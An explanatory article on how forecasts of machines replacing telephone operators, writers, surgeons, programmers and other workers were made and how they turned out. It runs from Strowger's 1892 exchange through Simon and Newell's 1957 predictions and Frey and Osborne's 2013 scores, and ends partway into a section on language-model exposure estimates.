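# Forecasts that machines would take over writing, surgery and other professional work: how they were made and how they turned out

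## What a forecast of automation claims and how to check it

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people used to do. Predictions about it are older than the computer, but since the 1950s many of them have concerned professional work. Scientists, economists and company founders have named dates by which machines would write, translate, diagnose illness and perform surgery. Some of these predictions came true, while others came true decades late or failed. People still argue about many of them because nobody settled beforehand what would count as success.

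A prediction of the form "machines will replace X by year Y" contains several claims, and some can turn out true while others turn out false.

### Tasks, occupations and the four claims

A task is one identifiable piece of work, such as closing a wound or drafting a press release. An occupation is a job as official statistics list it, and it consists of many tasks. The U.S. Census Bureau lists "telephone operator" as one occupation, but when AT&T, which came to run most of the American telephone network, classified its jobs in 1917, it listed a series of duties for operators. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how the work was divided. An "A" operator watched for the light of a waiting caller, took the request, timed the call and wrote the billing ticket. A "B" operator rang the other end, handling 800 to 1,000 calls an hour at peak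 times. Others looked up numbers, built long-distance connections or dealt with faults on the line. A machine that connects local calls does one part of this work, much as a program that reads scans does one part of a radiologist's job.

Take an invented forecast, "software will replace proofreaders by 2035". It contains four claims:

- Capability claim: a machine will be able to do the task at a stated standard by a stated date. (By 2035, software will catch as many errors on a page as a professional proofreader does.)
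- Coverage claim: the tasks that the machine can do make up most of the occupation. (Catching errors fills most of a proofreader's working day.)
- Adoption claim: people will buy the machine, permit it and use it. (Publishers will send books to press with no human check.)
- Employment claim: fewer people will work in the occupation as a result. (Publishers will employ fewer proofreaders in 2035 than they do now.)

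Forecasters often state only the first and last of these four claims. Anyone who hears that a machine can do a task and concludes that the people who do it will lose their jobs has assumed the middle two.

### Telephone operators, 1892 to 1983

The replacement of telephone operators is a good example because all four claims came true and historians can date each one. In 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a switch that connected calls without an operator. Most historians think he suspected the operators of sending his customers to a competitor, according to MIT Technology Review's *No Operator, Please* (2000). On 3 November 1892 he and his partners opened an automatic exchange in La Porte, Indiana. The New York Tribune predicted that the system would "do away with the sometimes impudent and lazy girls at the central station."

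When the capability claim came true depends on the standard, and two standards give dates about 25 years apart. Machines could connect a call without a switchboard operator in 1892, but AT&T wanted more than that. It tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and concluded that it offered no "material savings or better service than manual" operation. The machines did not match operators on speed and errors until around 1917, when the company's engineers began to recommend them for local calls in large cities.

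Those engineers also expected mechanical switching to cut the need for operators by 70 to 80 per cent. Exchanges would still need people for long-distance calls, enquiries, emergencies and subscribers without a dial. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared 261 American cities of up to 100,000 people that converted to dial service by 1940 with about 2,600 that did not. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent almost immediately after a conversion.

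The estimate matches the engineers' figure less closely than it seems to. The engineers were thinking of all operators in large cities, while the estimate covers young, white, American-born women in smaller ones. Young women did most of the simple switching that the machines took over, and older, more experienced operators did the work that remained. But Feigenbaum and Gross found effects of similar size in larger cities using a different method.

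Adoption took far longer than anything else. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dials served 32 per cent of its telephones by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. Its last exchange to convert, on Santa Catalina Island in California, did so on 4 June 1978, 89 years after Strowger's invention. An independent company in Bryant Pond, Maine, used its switchboard until 1983. The Maine State Museum's *Bryant Pond switchboard* describes it as the last commercial switchboard in the United States.

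AT&T was slow to replace its operators even though it had money, engineers and its own equipment factory. In Feigenbaum and Gross's study of the company, part of the reason is that nearly everything else in the business depended on the operator. She timed calls for billing and helped callers who did not know the number. Telephone numbers in big cities consisted of an exchange name and four digits, and callers could not dial the name until AT&T printed letters beside the numbers on the dial. The company also had to issue new directories, teach the public to dial, hire technicians, change its accounts and persuade regulators to approve new rates. Preparing one exchange took two or three years, although the changeover itself took minutes.

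The other part is that possible connections multiply much faster than subscribers. A network of *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers can make just over a billion different pairs. Manual switching therefore became much more expensive in big cities, where each call might pass through several operators, but stayed cheap in small towns, where a machine would save little. David Price, whose history is summarised in Conversable Economist's *Telephone switchboard operators rise and fall* (2020), puts more weight on the machines, because early automatic switches also cost more per customer as a network grew, a problem that digital switching solved only in the 1960s. The order in which cities converted favours the first explanation, at least for AT&T up to 1940, because larger cities went first and population explained the pattern far better than wages, schooling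 or union activity did. The Depression and wartime limits on copper then slowed conversion further. In Bryant Pond, residents formed a Don't Yank the Crank Committee, hired a lawyer and fought the conversion for nearly two years, according to the Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper.

The employment claim came true in individual cities long before it came true nationally. The census counted 190,000 operators in 1920, 249,000 in 1930 and 214,000 in 1940. The total then rose to 372,000 in 1960 and 420,000 in 1970, when the conversion was almost over. Growth in the telephone network and in private switchboards at offices, hotels and hospitals had created more work than the conversion removed, an effect that recurs in other occupations. The national figure fell sharply only after 1970. Telephone companies employed about 40,000 operators in 1984, and Data USA's *Telephone operators* gives 27,682 for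 all employers in 2023.

Feigenbaum and Gross also studied what happened to the women themselves. They traced individual operators from one census to the next, using family trees compiled by amateur genealogists because most women changed their names when they married. Ten years later, operators whose city had converted were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to be operators than they would otherwise have been. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

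Young women who came of working age after the conversion did better. The estimated change in the share of them in work was 0.03 percentage points, on an average of about 40 per cent. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share in secretarial work rose by about 0.5 points and in restaurant work by about 0.8. Much of the secretarial growth came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. The finding of no overall loss is a little fragile, because the data only just rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operators' jobs, and at a weaker level of confidence than economists usually require. In the cities that the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after a conversion. A forecast in 1920 that dial telephones would ruin young women's job prospects would have been wrong in most places, but the same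 forecast about the operators working at the time would have been much closer.

### Four verdicts

Each of the four claims needs its own verdict. A claim is right if it came true by its own standard and date, late if it came true afterwards, and wrong if the date has passed and it has not come true, or if the opposite has happened. It is not yet due if the date still lies ahead. A verdict of wrong can later change to late, because a machine that cannot do a task today may do it in ten years. A late forecast is still a failure, though a milder one, because it would have harmed anyone who planned a career or a hospital around the date.

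Several forecasts about telephone operators can be scored this way. The engineers' 1917 estimate of coverage was about right. A witness warning at congressional hearings in 1940 held that telephone service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized" within a few years. As a claim about adoption, that was too early by more than three decades.

The Tribune's forecast is harder to score because it gave no year. Machines did replace the girls at the central station, so everything it predicted came true. Without a date, though, a reader could have judged it a failure in 1910 and a success in 1990. The newspaper could have answered the 1910 reader that the change was still to come.

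The same problem affects forecasts that nothing will change. In a 1964 book on women's work, Elizabeth Faulkner Baker listed ten kinds of call, from emergency calls to conference calls, that no machine would "completely handle" in the foreseeable future. She cited an AT&T executive who expected to need "about the same number of operators we need now, perhaps more." In 1970 there were 48,000 more operators than in 1960, so both forecasts would have looked right. By 1984 the executive was plainly wrong. Baker's forecast has a second weakness, the word "completely". It would hold if even one kind of call still occasionally needed a person, so a fixed date would not have made it a fair test.

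The American Interest recounts two forecasts by John Diebold, a consultant who did much to popularise the word "automation". He predicted that videophones would be commonplace by 1969. "Commonplace" is vague, but it was clear in 1969 that he had been wrong. He also thought a three-day working week was a distinct possibility, though not in the near future. That forecast can't be proved wrong because it sets no date.

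### Why lists of failed predictions mislead

Collections of old forecasts are popular, and most of them consist of forecasts that were wrong. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of technology, lists a century of worries about automation decade by decade, including a 1922 commencement speech, *Time* magazine's 1961 article "The Automation Jobless" and Jeremy Rifkin's 1995 book *The End of Work*. The list is a fair record of forecasts that machines would leave most people without work, and those forecasts have a poor record. It mentions musicians who suffered from recorded sound, but omits telephone operators and people who underestimated automation, such as Baker's executive.

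Forecasts that come true are easy to forget. *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* (Weber, 2021), an essay for the Computer History Museum, explains this with a term from conservation, "shifting baselines". A young fisherwoman does not know that her catch is small because she never saw the larger ones of the past. Similarly, few people now miss bus conductors, meter readers, punched-card operators or telephone operators, so few remember that anyone predicted those jobs would disappear.

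Forecasters can look less accurate than they are if people mostly repeat the predictions that failed. Suppose forecasters make 100 predictions, of which 50 come true and 50 fail, and people go on repeating nine in ten of the failures but only one in ten of the successes. The predictions still in circulation will be 45 failures and 5 successes. Even a careful study of them will conclude that forecasters are wrong 90 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

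The bias can also favor forecasts that came true. The Tribune's line about La Porte probably survives because Strowger's switch succeeded and magazines still tell the story. Newspapers must have made similar promises about inventions that nobody now writes about. Feigenbaum and Gross picked the telephone case because the occupation was large and the changeover was sudden and easy to date, which is rare. The case shows that a forecast of replacement can come true in full, but it doesn't show how often that happens. To measure that, one has to choose the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, for instance by taking every item in a single survey or every occupation in a single table, and then score all of them.

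## Forecasts by the founders of artificial intelligence, 1949 to 1965

The first computer to run a program from its own memory did so at the University of Manchester in June 1948. Within a year people at the university were arguing about what such machines would never do. Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon and professor there, gave a lecture in 1949 called "The Mind of Mechanical Man". He said that nobody should call a machine the equal of a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by shuffling symbols, and know that it had done so.

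Alan Turing, the mathematician who had laid down much of the theory of computing, was also at Manchester. Jefferson's lecture prompted his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", according to Garrison, Morton and Norman, in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*. Turing argued that by Jefferson's standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same is true of other people. In practice, everyone assumes that other people think because they talk sense. Turing proposed to judge a machine the same way, by questioning it about a sonnet it had written. The examiner might ask why the sonnet compares someone to a summer's day, and whether a spring day would do as well. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss the machine as a contrivance if it kept giving sensible answers.

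Only Turing's standard can be used to score a forecast. He predicted that by about 2000 a computer would hold a typed conversation so well that an average questioner would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. No program managed that by 2000, but language models did in the 2020s, about a quarter of a century late. The same models write sonnets and can produce reasons for their choice of words. It is still an open question whether they meet Jefferson's standard, as it was in 1949, because no experiment would settle it.

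### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, a social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. Its members used mathematics to plan such things as production schedules. He had prepared the speech with Allen Newell, a colleague at Carnegie and the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In the published version, Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, predicted that within ten years:

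- a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music in which critics found considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or general statements about how such programs behave.

Simon and Newell called a problem well-structured if it could be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure, and ill-structured if it couldn't. They conceded that most executive decisions are ill-structured. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words rather than numbers. But they believed that computers could now handle such problems with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that steer a search towards likely answers without trying every possibility.

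Their best evidence was a program called the Logic Theorist, which they wrote with the RAND programmer J. C. Shaw. It compared its current position with the target theorem and chose steps that reduced the difference. Burck (1964) reported in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* that the program found its own proofs of theorems in Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, at least one of them shorter than the original. The speech also mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors and one that played a fair game of checkers. At the University of Illinois, the ILLIAC computer composed music in the style of Palestrina, and a judge whom Simon trusted found it "aesthetically interesting". Simon warned his audience that there were still very few examples.

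The evidence for the chess forecast was thin. Hans Berliner, a strong player who later wrote chess programs, had read the reports on the program that Newell, Shaw and Simon were developing. In a memoir reproduced in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he recalls laughing at the forecast because the program had never played a tournament game and showed serious weaknesses even in casual ones.

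Richard Bellman, a mathematician known for a method of optimising decisions made in stages, opened his objection, *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving"* (1958), with joking advice to forecasters: "Never make negative predictions." The joke has some logic, since a single machine can refute a "never", but Simon and Newell had risked being proved wrong just as much by naming a year. Bellman's more serious complaint was about their claim that machines already existed "that think, that learn, and that create". He called it irresponsible to use those words of machines without defining them. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell answered that they meant by the words exactly what people mean when they apply them to human beings. This left open how anyone could check whether a machine created in the human sense. Their chess prediction did not have this problem, because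 the result of a match could settle it.

In 1964, three years before they were due, Simon still stood by all four forecasts. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, told Burck that no chess program played much better than an advanced novice.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, about thirty years after the forecast deadline. Simon had expected a program to win by using the heuristics of human experts. Gigerenzer and Goldstein point out in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that Deep Blue won by calculating very fast, and that one of its programmers denied it was an artificial intelligence project at all.

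The theorem also came late. In 1976 two mathematicians at Illinois used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, but they had devised the proof themselves. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory found a proof of the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Few people outside the subject would have called it important. The prediction was 29 years late if this proof counts, and later still if it does not.

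The music prediction is harder to date, because Simon and Newell did not specify which critics had to approve, or how many. The ILLIAC's music was still a curiosity in 1967. Thirty years later, an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece written by composer David Cope's program for Bach. But the listeners were not critics and the piece was an imitation, so it is generous to say that the prediction came true late.

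The psychology prediction was wrong. Many psychologists did come to describe the mind as a processor of information, but most of their theories have never been programs. The change was also slow. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which would be expected to adopt the idea early, was still running no simulations of thought in 1969. In 1965–66 staff used its computer for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Gigerenzer and Goldstein think psychologists accepted the idea only once they had their own computers, from the late 1970s.

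Simon judged his four predictions more kindly. In a 1998 email, preserved in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. In 1994 he told *Omni* magazine that only the chess prediction had failed, and that it was off by a factor of four. Berliner recalled Simon telling him that such predictions were good for science because they drew researchers towards important goals. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a predicted date is credible.

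### "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?"

After making forecasts about games and theorems, Simon turned to jobs in his 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", which describes what a company would look like in 1985. He wrote that in "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" with machines.

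He argued that the technical ability of machines "says nothing of how we shall use them", and he did not forecast the end of office work. He thought their use would depend on cost, and he worked out the consequences with the principle of comparative advantage, which economists had long used to explain trade. Under this principle, a worker, a country or a machine should do the work at which its lead over the alternatives is greatest, even if it would be better at everything.

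His example compares bookkeepers with stenographers, who took dictation. If computers did arithmetic a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but took dictation only a hundred times faster than stenographers, he expected companies to employ fewer bookkeepers per thousand staff and more stenographers. An invented office with an eight-hour day shows why:

| | Adding ledger entries | Typing dictated letters |
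|---|---|---|
| One person, per hour | 200 | 5 |
| One computer, per hour | 200,000 | 500 |
| The office's daily work | 160,000 | 400 |
| People needed without a computer | 100 | 10 |
| Computer time needed | 48 minutes | 48 minutes |

Suppose the office can get only 48 minutes of computer time a day, enough to replace either its 10 stenographers or its 100 bookkeepers. It will replace the bookkeepers, although the computer types a hundred times faster than any stenographer. Stenographers then make up the whole staff, up from 91 per thousand employees, though the office has hired none. Simon applied the same reasoning to managers. If computers were a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, executives would spend their time on grievances.

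The argument depends on computer time being scarce or expensive. If clerks cost $2 an hour, an hour of computing replaces $2,000 worth of adding or $200 worth of typing. If that hour costs $500, the office will buy it for adding and keep its stenographers. If the price falls to $100, the computer is cheaper for typing too, and stenographers can keep the work only by accepting less than $1 an hour. Comparative advantage therefore predicts which work machines will take first, but it does not guarantee that the people left with the rest will earn as much as before. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already warned of this in his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, quoted in Language Log's *AI panics*. He compared the automatic machine to slave labour and said that anyone competing with it would have to accept a slave's terms.

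Simon then considered how long people would keep their lead over machines in flexible problem-solving, in the use of their senses and hands, and in having legs that can carry these abilities over rough ground. He expected machines to match the brain first. He thought this was "not far off" and would be surprised if it took more than ten years. "We are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs," he wrote. He reasoned that the only ways to cope with unpredictable surroundings are to build something adaptable or to simplify the surroundings, as a railway company does when it lays track. Machines would take over wherever a company could simplify the surroundings, and people would keep the rest of the work. He expected fewer people in day-to-day production and more in maintenance, design and personal service, and wrote that "perhaps more of us will be salesmen."

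This context changes the meaning of Simon's most quoted line, that machines would within twenty years be capable of "any work that a man can do". The line appears in many collections of failed forecasts, including *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), an essay by a computer science teacher who dates it to 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960 and includes the next sentence, in which Simon listed jobs that people would keep for economic reasons, such as driving earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. Simon was wrong about what machines would be capable of by 1980, but he expected people to still have work.

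### Why the dates failed and the order lasted

Simon's dates were typical of the period. In 1950 Wiener expected the new machines to come into their own within ten to twenty years, and to cause unemployment that would make the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". The British statistician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be improving their own design by 1978. Samuel thought, in Burck's article, that in twenty years or so businessmen might discuss their problems with a computer almost as they did with an employee. This happened about forty years later than he suggested.

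These forecasters had seen programs succeed on small, well-defined problems. A theorem in logic is a short string of symbols with fixed rules for changing them. Simon and Newell had said themselves that most office work is not like this, and they had no program that could do it. They also expected progress to come from writing down how experts think. Experts often could not explain this, and the methods that eventually worked needed far more computation than anyone could buy in 1957. In 1983 Simon told Creative Computing that computing power had become cheap enough to make many of these schemes economical only "within the last five or ten years".

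Simon's forecast that hands would be harder to replace than reasoning could be right even if both turned out to be much harder to replace than he expected. In 2026 computers prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while no robot can do a hotel cleaner's day's work. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar observation in the 1980s, now known as Moravec's paradox. Factory robots, the first of which General Motors installed in 1961, are not a counterexample, because a car plant brings each part to the same spot in the same position, and Simon expected machines to outdo people in such simplified surroundings. Wiener had thought that the machine would play "no favorites" between manual and white-collar labour, and on that point Simon's forecast was more accurate.

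The economist Richard Langlois wrote in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002) that the essay's predictions, unlike Simon's better-known forecasts, "hold up remarkably well". He had good grounds for saying so about the kinds of work people do, since machines had absorbed routine, well-defined tasks and people had moved into service, design and maintenance. Simon was also right about employment as a whole. In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he replied to the economist Robert Heilbroner, who feared long-term unemployment, that automation had pushed workers out of farming and manufacturing but not out of the labour market. Sixty years later, most adults in rich countries still have jobs.

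But Langlois reached his verdict by setting the dates aside. He acknowledged that nobody had duplicated human problem-solving in the 1970s, then argued that the language of prediction obscured the real issues. Machines could not perform every function in an organization by 1985, and they still can't in 2026. Simon's illustration about bookkeepers and stenographers also turned out backwards. The United States still has more than a million bookkeeping clerks, who now use software to do the adding, while stenographers have almost disappeared outside the courts, partly because managers learned to type. Simon had offered his figures only as a supposition, but the outcome shows how much such a forecast depends on guessing the ratios correctly. *Herbert Simon, 1916--2001*, a reading list on the statistician Cosma Shalizi's website, is harsher than Langlois about the book in which Simon developed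 these ideas, describing him as wrong about the long-term effects of computers, though no more so than everyone else.

In 2002, Langlois expected engineers to keep building machines that excelled at one narrow task, because that made economic sense, and people to keep the work that required judgement in unclear situations. Language models now draft sick-leave policies, a task that Simon and Newell had given as an example of a problem beyond the methods of their day. This is evidence against Langlois's account of what people would keep, and for Simon's guess that machines would take over mental work before manual work.

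### The forecast about programmers

In the 1960 essay, Simon forecast that programming was far more likely to "become extinct" as an occupation than to become all-powerful, because computers would increasingly program themselves. He was replying to some of his contemporaries, who feared that programmers would become a powerful elite inside companies. He set no date for the forecast. In 2025 the AI researcher Andrew Ng quoted the line as an example of bad career advice and argued that more people should learn to code as coding gets easier.

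The number of programmers grew over the sixty years after Simon forecast their extinction. The United States had at least 100,000 by 1967, according to *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over*, and about 1.7 million software developers in 2024. The narrower occupation of "computer programmer", someone who writes code to another person's design, has shrunk to 121,200 jobs, its lowest level since 1980. In 2026 computers write much of the world's new code, as Simon expected, but many people still work at deciding what the code should do.

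## Forecasts built from descriptions of tasks

Herbert Simon had to make up his figures about bookkeepers and stenographers. Later forecasters could look up what people do at work in the U.S. Department of Labor's detailed descriptions of occupations, formerly published in a printed *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and now in an online database called O\*NET. From 2003 researchers used these descriptions to sort work into what computers could and could not do, and later to score hundreds of occupations. Writers ranked among the safest fifth of American occupations in 2013, but near the top of a list of the most exposed in 2023.

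### Routine tasks and tacit knowledge

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane classed a task as routine if a machine could do it by following explicit, programmed rules. Their example of such a machine was the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions on punched cards. Computers also follow stored instructions, but much faster, so they can replace people at tasks such as adding up ledgers or moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line. They credited Simon's 1960 essay with introducing many of their ideas.

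Autor and colleagues called a task routine if someone could write down the rules for doing it. In 2003 nobody could write rules that would take a car through city traffic, so they counted driving as nonroutine, even for someone who drives to work every day. They also counted reading the handwriting on a cheque as nonroutine. They explained this by tacit knowledge, which means knowing how to do something without being able to state the rules for it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had written in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was that a reader can get something from a poem that the rules of rhyme do not contain. By this argument, a programmer could make a computer rhyme but could not give it rules for judging which poems are good. Surgery also depends on tacit knowledge, because surgeons learn from years of operating how hard to pull on a piece of tissue,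 and few could put that into numbers.

Autor and colleagues did more than predict that computers would leave nonroutine work alone. They expected cheap computing to make the people who do it more valuable, and they showed why with a simple equation:

Q = (R + C)^(1−a) × N^a

Here Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computing power, N is nonroutine labour and a is a number between 0 and 1. The formula adds R and C because computers can do the same work as clerks, and multiplies the sum by N because production needs both routine and nonroutine work. If a is one half and a unit of computing costs p, employers will pay p for a unit of routine labour and 1/(4p) for a unit of nonroutine labour. When the price of computing halves, clerks' pay for the same work also halves, while pay for nonroutine work doubles. Clerks can avoid this pay cut only by moving into nonroutine work, which the model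 allows.

Autor and colleagues classed legal writing and medical diagnosis as nonroutine tasks, so their model implied a good outlook for writers, with computers searching the archives and people doing the writing. Surgeons' diagnoses and decisions also counted as nonroutine thinking, but the model left out nonroutine manual work, such as operating, because Autor and colleagues thought computers would neither replace it nor help much with it.

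The model described the past well. From the 1970s American workers did less and less routine work, and the change was greatest in the industries that computerised fastest. The change was small in the 1960s, before most firms had computers. Autor and colleagues estimated that the model could explain 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes inside occupations whose names stayed the same. As a forecast, though, the model depended on computers continuing to need explicit rules, and Autor and colleagues said only that computers needed them "at present". They noted that programs which learn patterns from examples, such as neural networks, were under development but had so far mattered little.

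Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but could hardly acquire "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception or mobility. His explanation was that animals have been evolving the ability to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent, so people find the old skills effortless and underestimate how much computation they take. Polanyi's argument applies equally to poets and surgeons, but Moravec's implies that surgeons would be much harder to replace, because writers work entirely with symbols.

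### Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations

By 2013 software could read handwriting, and Google had cars that drove themselves on public roads. Nobody had written down the rules for either. The programs had found patterns in large collections of examples. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, concluded that computers could take over almost any task for which enough data existed, unless an engineering bottleneck stood in the way. An engineering bottleneck is an ability that they judged machines would lack for another decade or two. They identified three, and picked nine O\*NET variables to measure how much of each an occupation needs:

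- Perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job involves cramped spaces.
- Creative intelligence: originality, and knowledge of the fine arts.
- Social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, read the O\*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one by hand. They gave an occupation a 1 if they judged that the best existing equipment could do every task in the job, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They chose the occupations they were most confident about, and gave a 0 to lawyers, chief executives, fashion designers, and physicians and surgeons.

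A statistical method called a Gaussian process classifier extended these labels to all 702 occupations. It treats an occupation's nine numbers as coordinates, so that similar occupations lie close together, and gives each one a hidden score, f, on the assumption that neighbours have similar scores. The score is high around occupations labelled 1 and low around those labelled 0. An unlabelled occupation gets its score mostly from its nearest labelled neighbours, and one that is far from all of them gets a score near 0. A logistic formula turns the score into a probability:

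P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. A score of −3.2 gives about 0.04, close to the figure for writers, and −5.5 gives about 0.004, close to the figure for surgeons.

| Occupation | Probability of computerisation | Rank (1 = safest of 702) | Hand label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral and maxillofacial surgeons | 0.0036 | 9 | none |
| Physicians and surgeons | 0.0042 | 15 | 0 |
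| Lawyers | 0.035 | 115 | 0 |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 | 123 | none |
| Software developers (applications) | 0.042 | 130 | none |
| Editors | 0.055 | 140 | none |
| Reporters and correspondents | 0.11 | 177 | none |

Occupations with a probability above 0.7 made up 47 per cent of American employment, and that figure made the study famous.

Frey and Osborne checked the method by hiding a random half of the 70 labels, training the classifier on the other half and testing how well it predicted the hidden ones. Its average AUC over 100 repetitions was 0.894. The AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 than to a randomly chosen one labelled 0. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. A simpler model, in which increasing a variable could only steadily raise or steadily lower the score, had an AUC of 0.827.

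The test shows that an occupation's nine numbers were usually enough to predict how Frey and Osborne had labelled it, but not that the labels were right. If the researchers had been wrong about creative work, the classifier would have learned the mistake and applied it to the other 632 occupations, and the AUC could still have been 0.894. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that nobody can tell whether an occupation is computerisable until someone has computerised it.

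Frey and Osborne's method almost guaranteed that surgeons would be rated safe from automation. O\*NET illustrates its manual dexterity scale with screwing in a light bulb at the low level, packing oranges into crates as fast as possible at the medium level, and performing open-heart surgery at the high level. Before presenting any results, Frey and Osborne sketched how risk might fall as a job demanded more perception and manipulation, and placed the surgeon at the safe end. They then labelled physicians and surgeons 0, and the classifier used that label in calculating the figure of 0.0042. The figure covers the whole medical profession, so it is the same for a heart surgeon, a psychiatrist and a radiologist.

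Dexterity seems to have done little to lower an occupation's risk score. Low-risk occupations averaged 22 for manual dexterity and high-risk occupations averaged 36, because many factory and kitchen jobs also need quick hands. Low-risk occupations scored higher for originality (51 against 32) and for caring for others (48 against 34). These are only averages, and the classifier could combine variables in complicated ways. But the surgeon's low risk score probably came more from the label assigned by hand and the time doctors spend with patients than from the difficulty of operating.

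Frey and Osborne did not label writers by hand, so the occupation's low score came from the nine variables. Their case for counting originality as a bottleneck rested on an argument by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. She pointed out that a computer can easily produce something new, but it also has to identify which new things are good. For that, someone would have to state our creative values clearly enough to put them into a program, and people disagree about those values and change them over time. Frey and Osborne therefore thought computers were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the next few decades.

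Frey and Osborne's view of creative work repeated Polanyi's argument and contradicted the rest of their study. They had just explained that programs could read handwriting although nobody had stated the rules, yet they assumed that someone would have to state the rules of creative work before a computer could do it. Language models, like handwriting software, did not need stated rules. They learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, and then from people's ratings of their answers, and they now write competent prose on almost any subject. Frey and Osborne came close to anticipating this in 2013, when they wrote that a computer would need a rich enough database and a way of measuring subtlety to make a subtle joke.

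### Checks on the 47 per cent

Frey and Osborne wrote that the jobs in the 47 per cent were "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They said they had not tried to estimate how many would disappear, but many people read the figure as a forecast of job losses. They were estimating what machines could do, and a job was labelled 1 only if a machine could do every task in it. They left out wages, regulation and public resistance, which affect adoption, and new demand, which affects employment.

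Critics first attacked the coverage claim. Every job in a high-scoring occupation counted towards the 47 per cent, although people with the same job title do different things. Many bookkeeping clerks, for example, also deal with customers. The economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks, and in 2016 they put the share of American jobs at high risk at 9 per cent. Scoring workers instead of job titles greatly reduced the estimate, but comparing the two figures does not establish which is closer to the truth, because Arntz and her colleagues based their estimates of what machines could do on Frey and Osborne's scores.

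Later employment figures are a better check. In 2021 Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that employment had grown in all 21 countries they studied between 2012 and 2019. It grew by 18 per cent in occupations at low risk of automation and by 6 per cent in those at high risk. They used a later risk measure, but it was also based on the hand labels of 2013. Michael Handel of the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics examined occupations that commentators had often described as threatened, and in 2022 reported little sign that they were losing jobs any faster than before.

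The labels therefore ranked occupations better than chance. This is weaker support than it looks, because routine work had been shrinking since the 1970s, and anyone who expected that to continue would have produced a similar ranking. The OECD figures also end three years before ChatGPT appeared, so they cannot be used to test Frey and Osborne's claims about creative work.

### Exposure to language models

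*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could speed up, which is easier to judge than whether a machine could do the whole job. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They called a task exposed if access to a language model would at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that are exposed. It does not measure whether anyone uses the model or whether workers gain or lose by it, and the paper gives no dates.

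Raters sorted O\*NET's tasks into three groups: tasks that a chatbot could speed up by itself, tasks that would need extra software built around the model, and tasks that neither could speed up enough. The extra software often did not exist yet, so Eloundou and colleagues reported three totals. One leaves out the tasks that need extra software, one counts them at half weight and one counts them in full. For an imaginary occupation with ten tasks, where five need only a chatbot, four need extra software and one falls in the third group, the totals are 50, 70 and 90 per cent.

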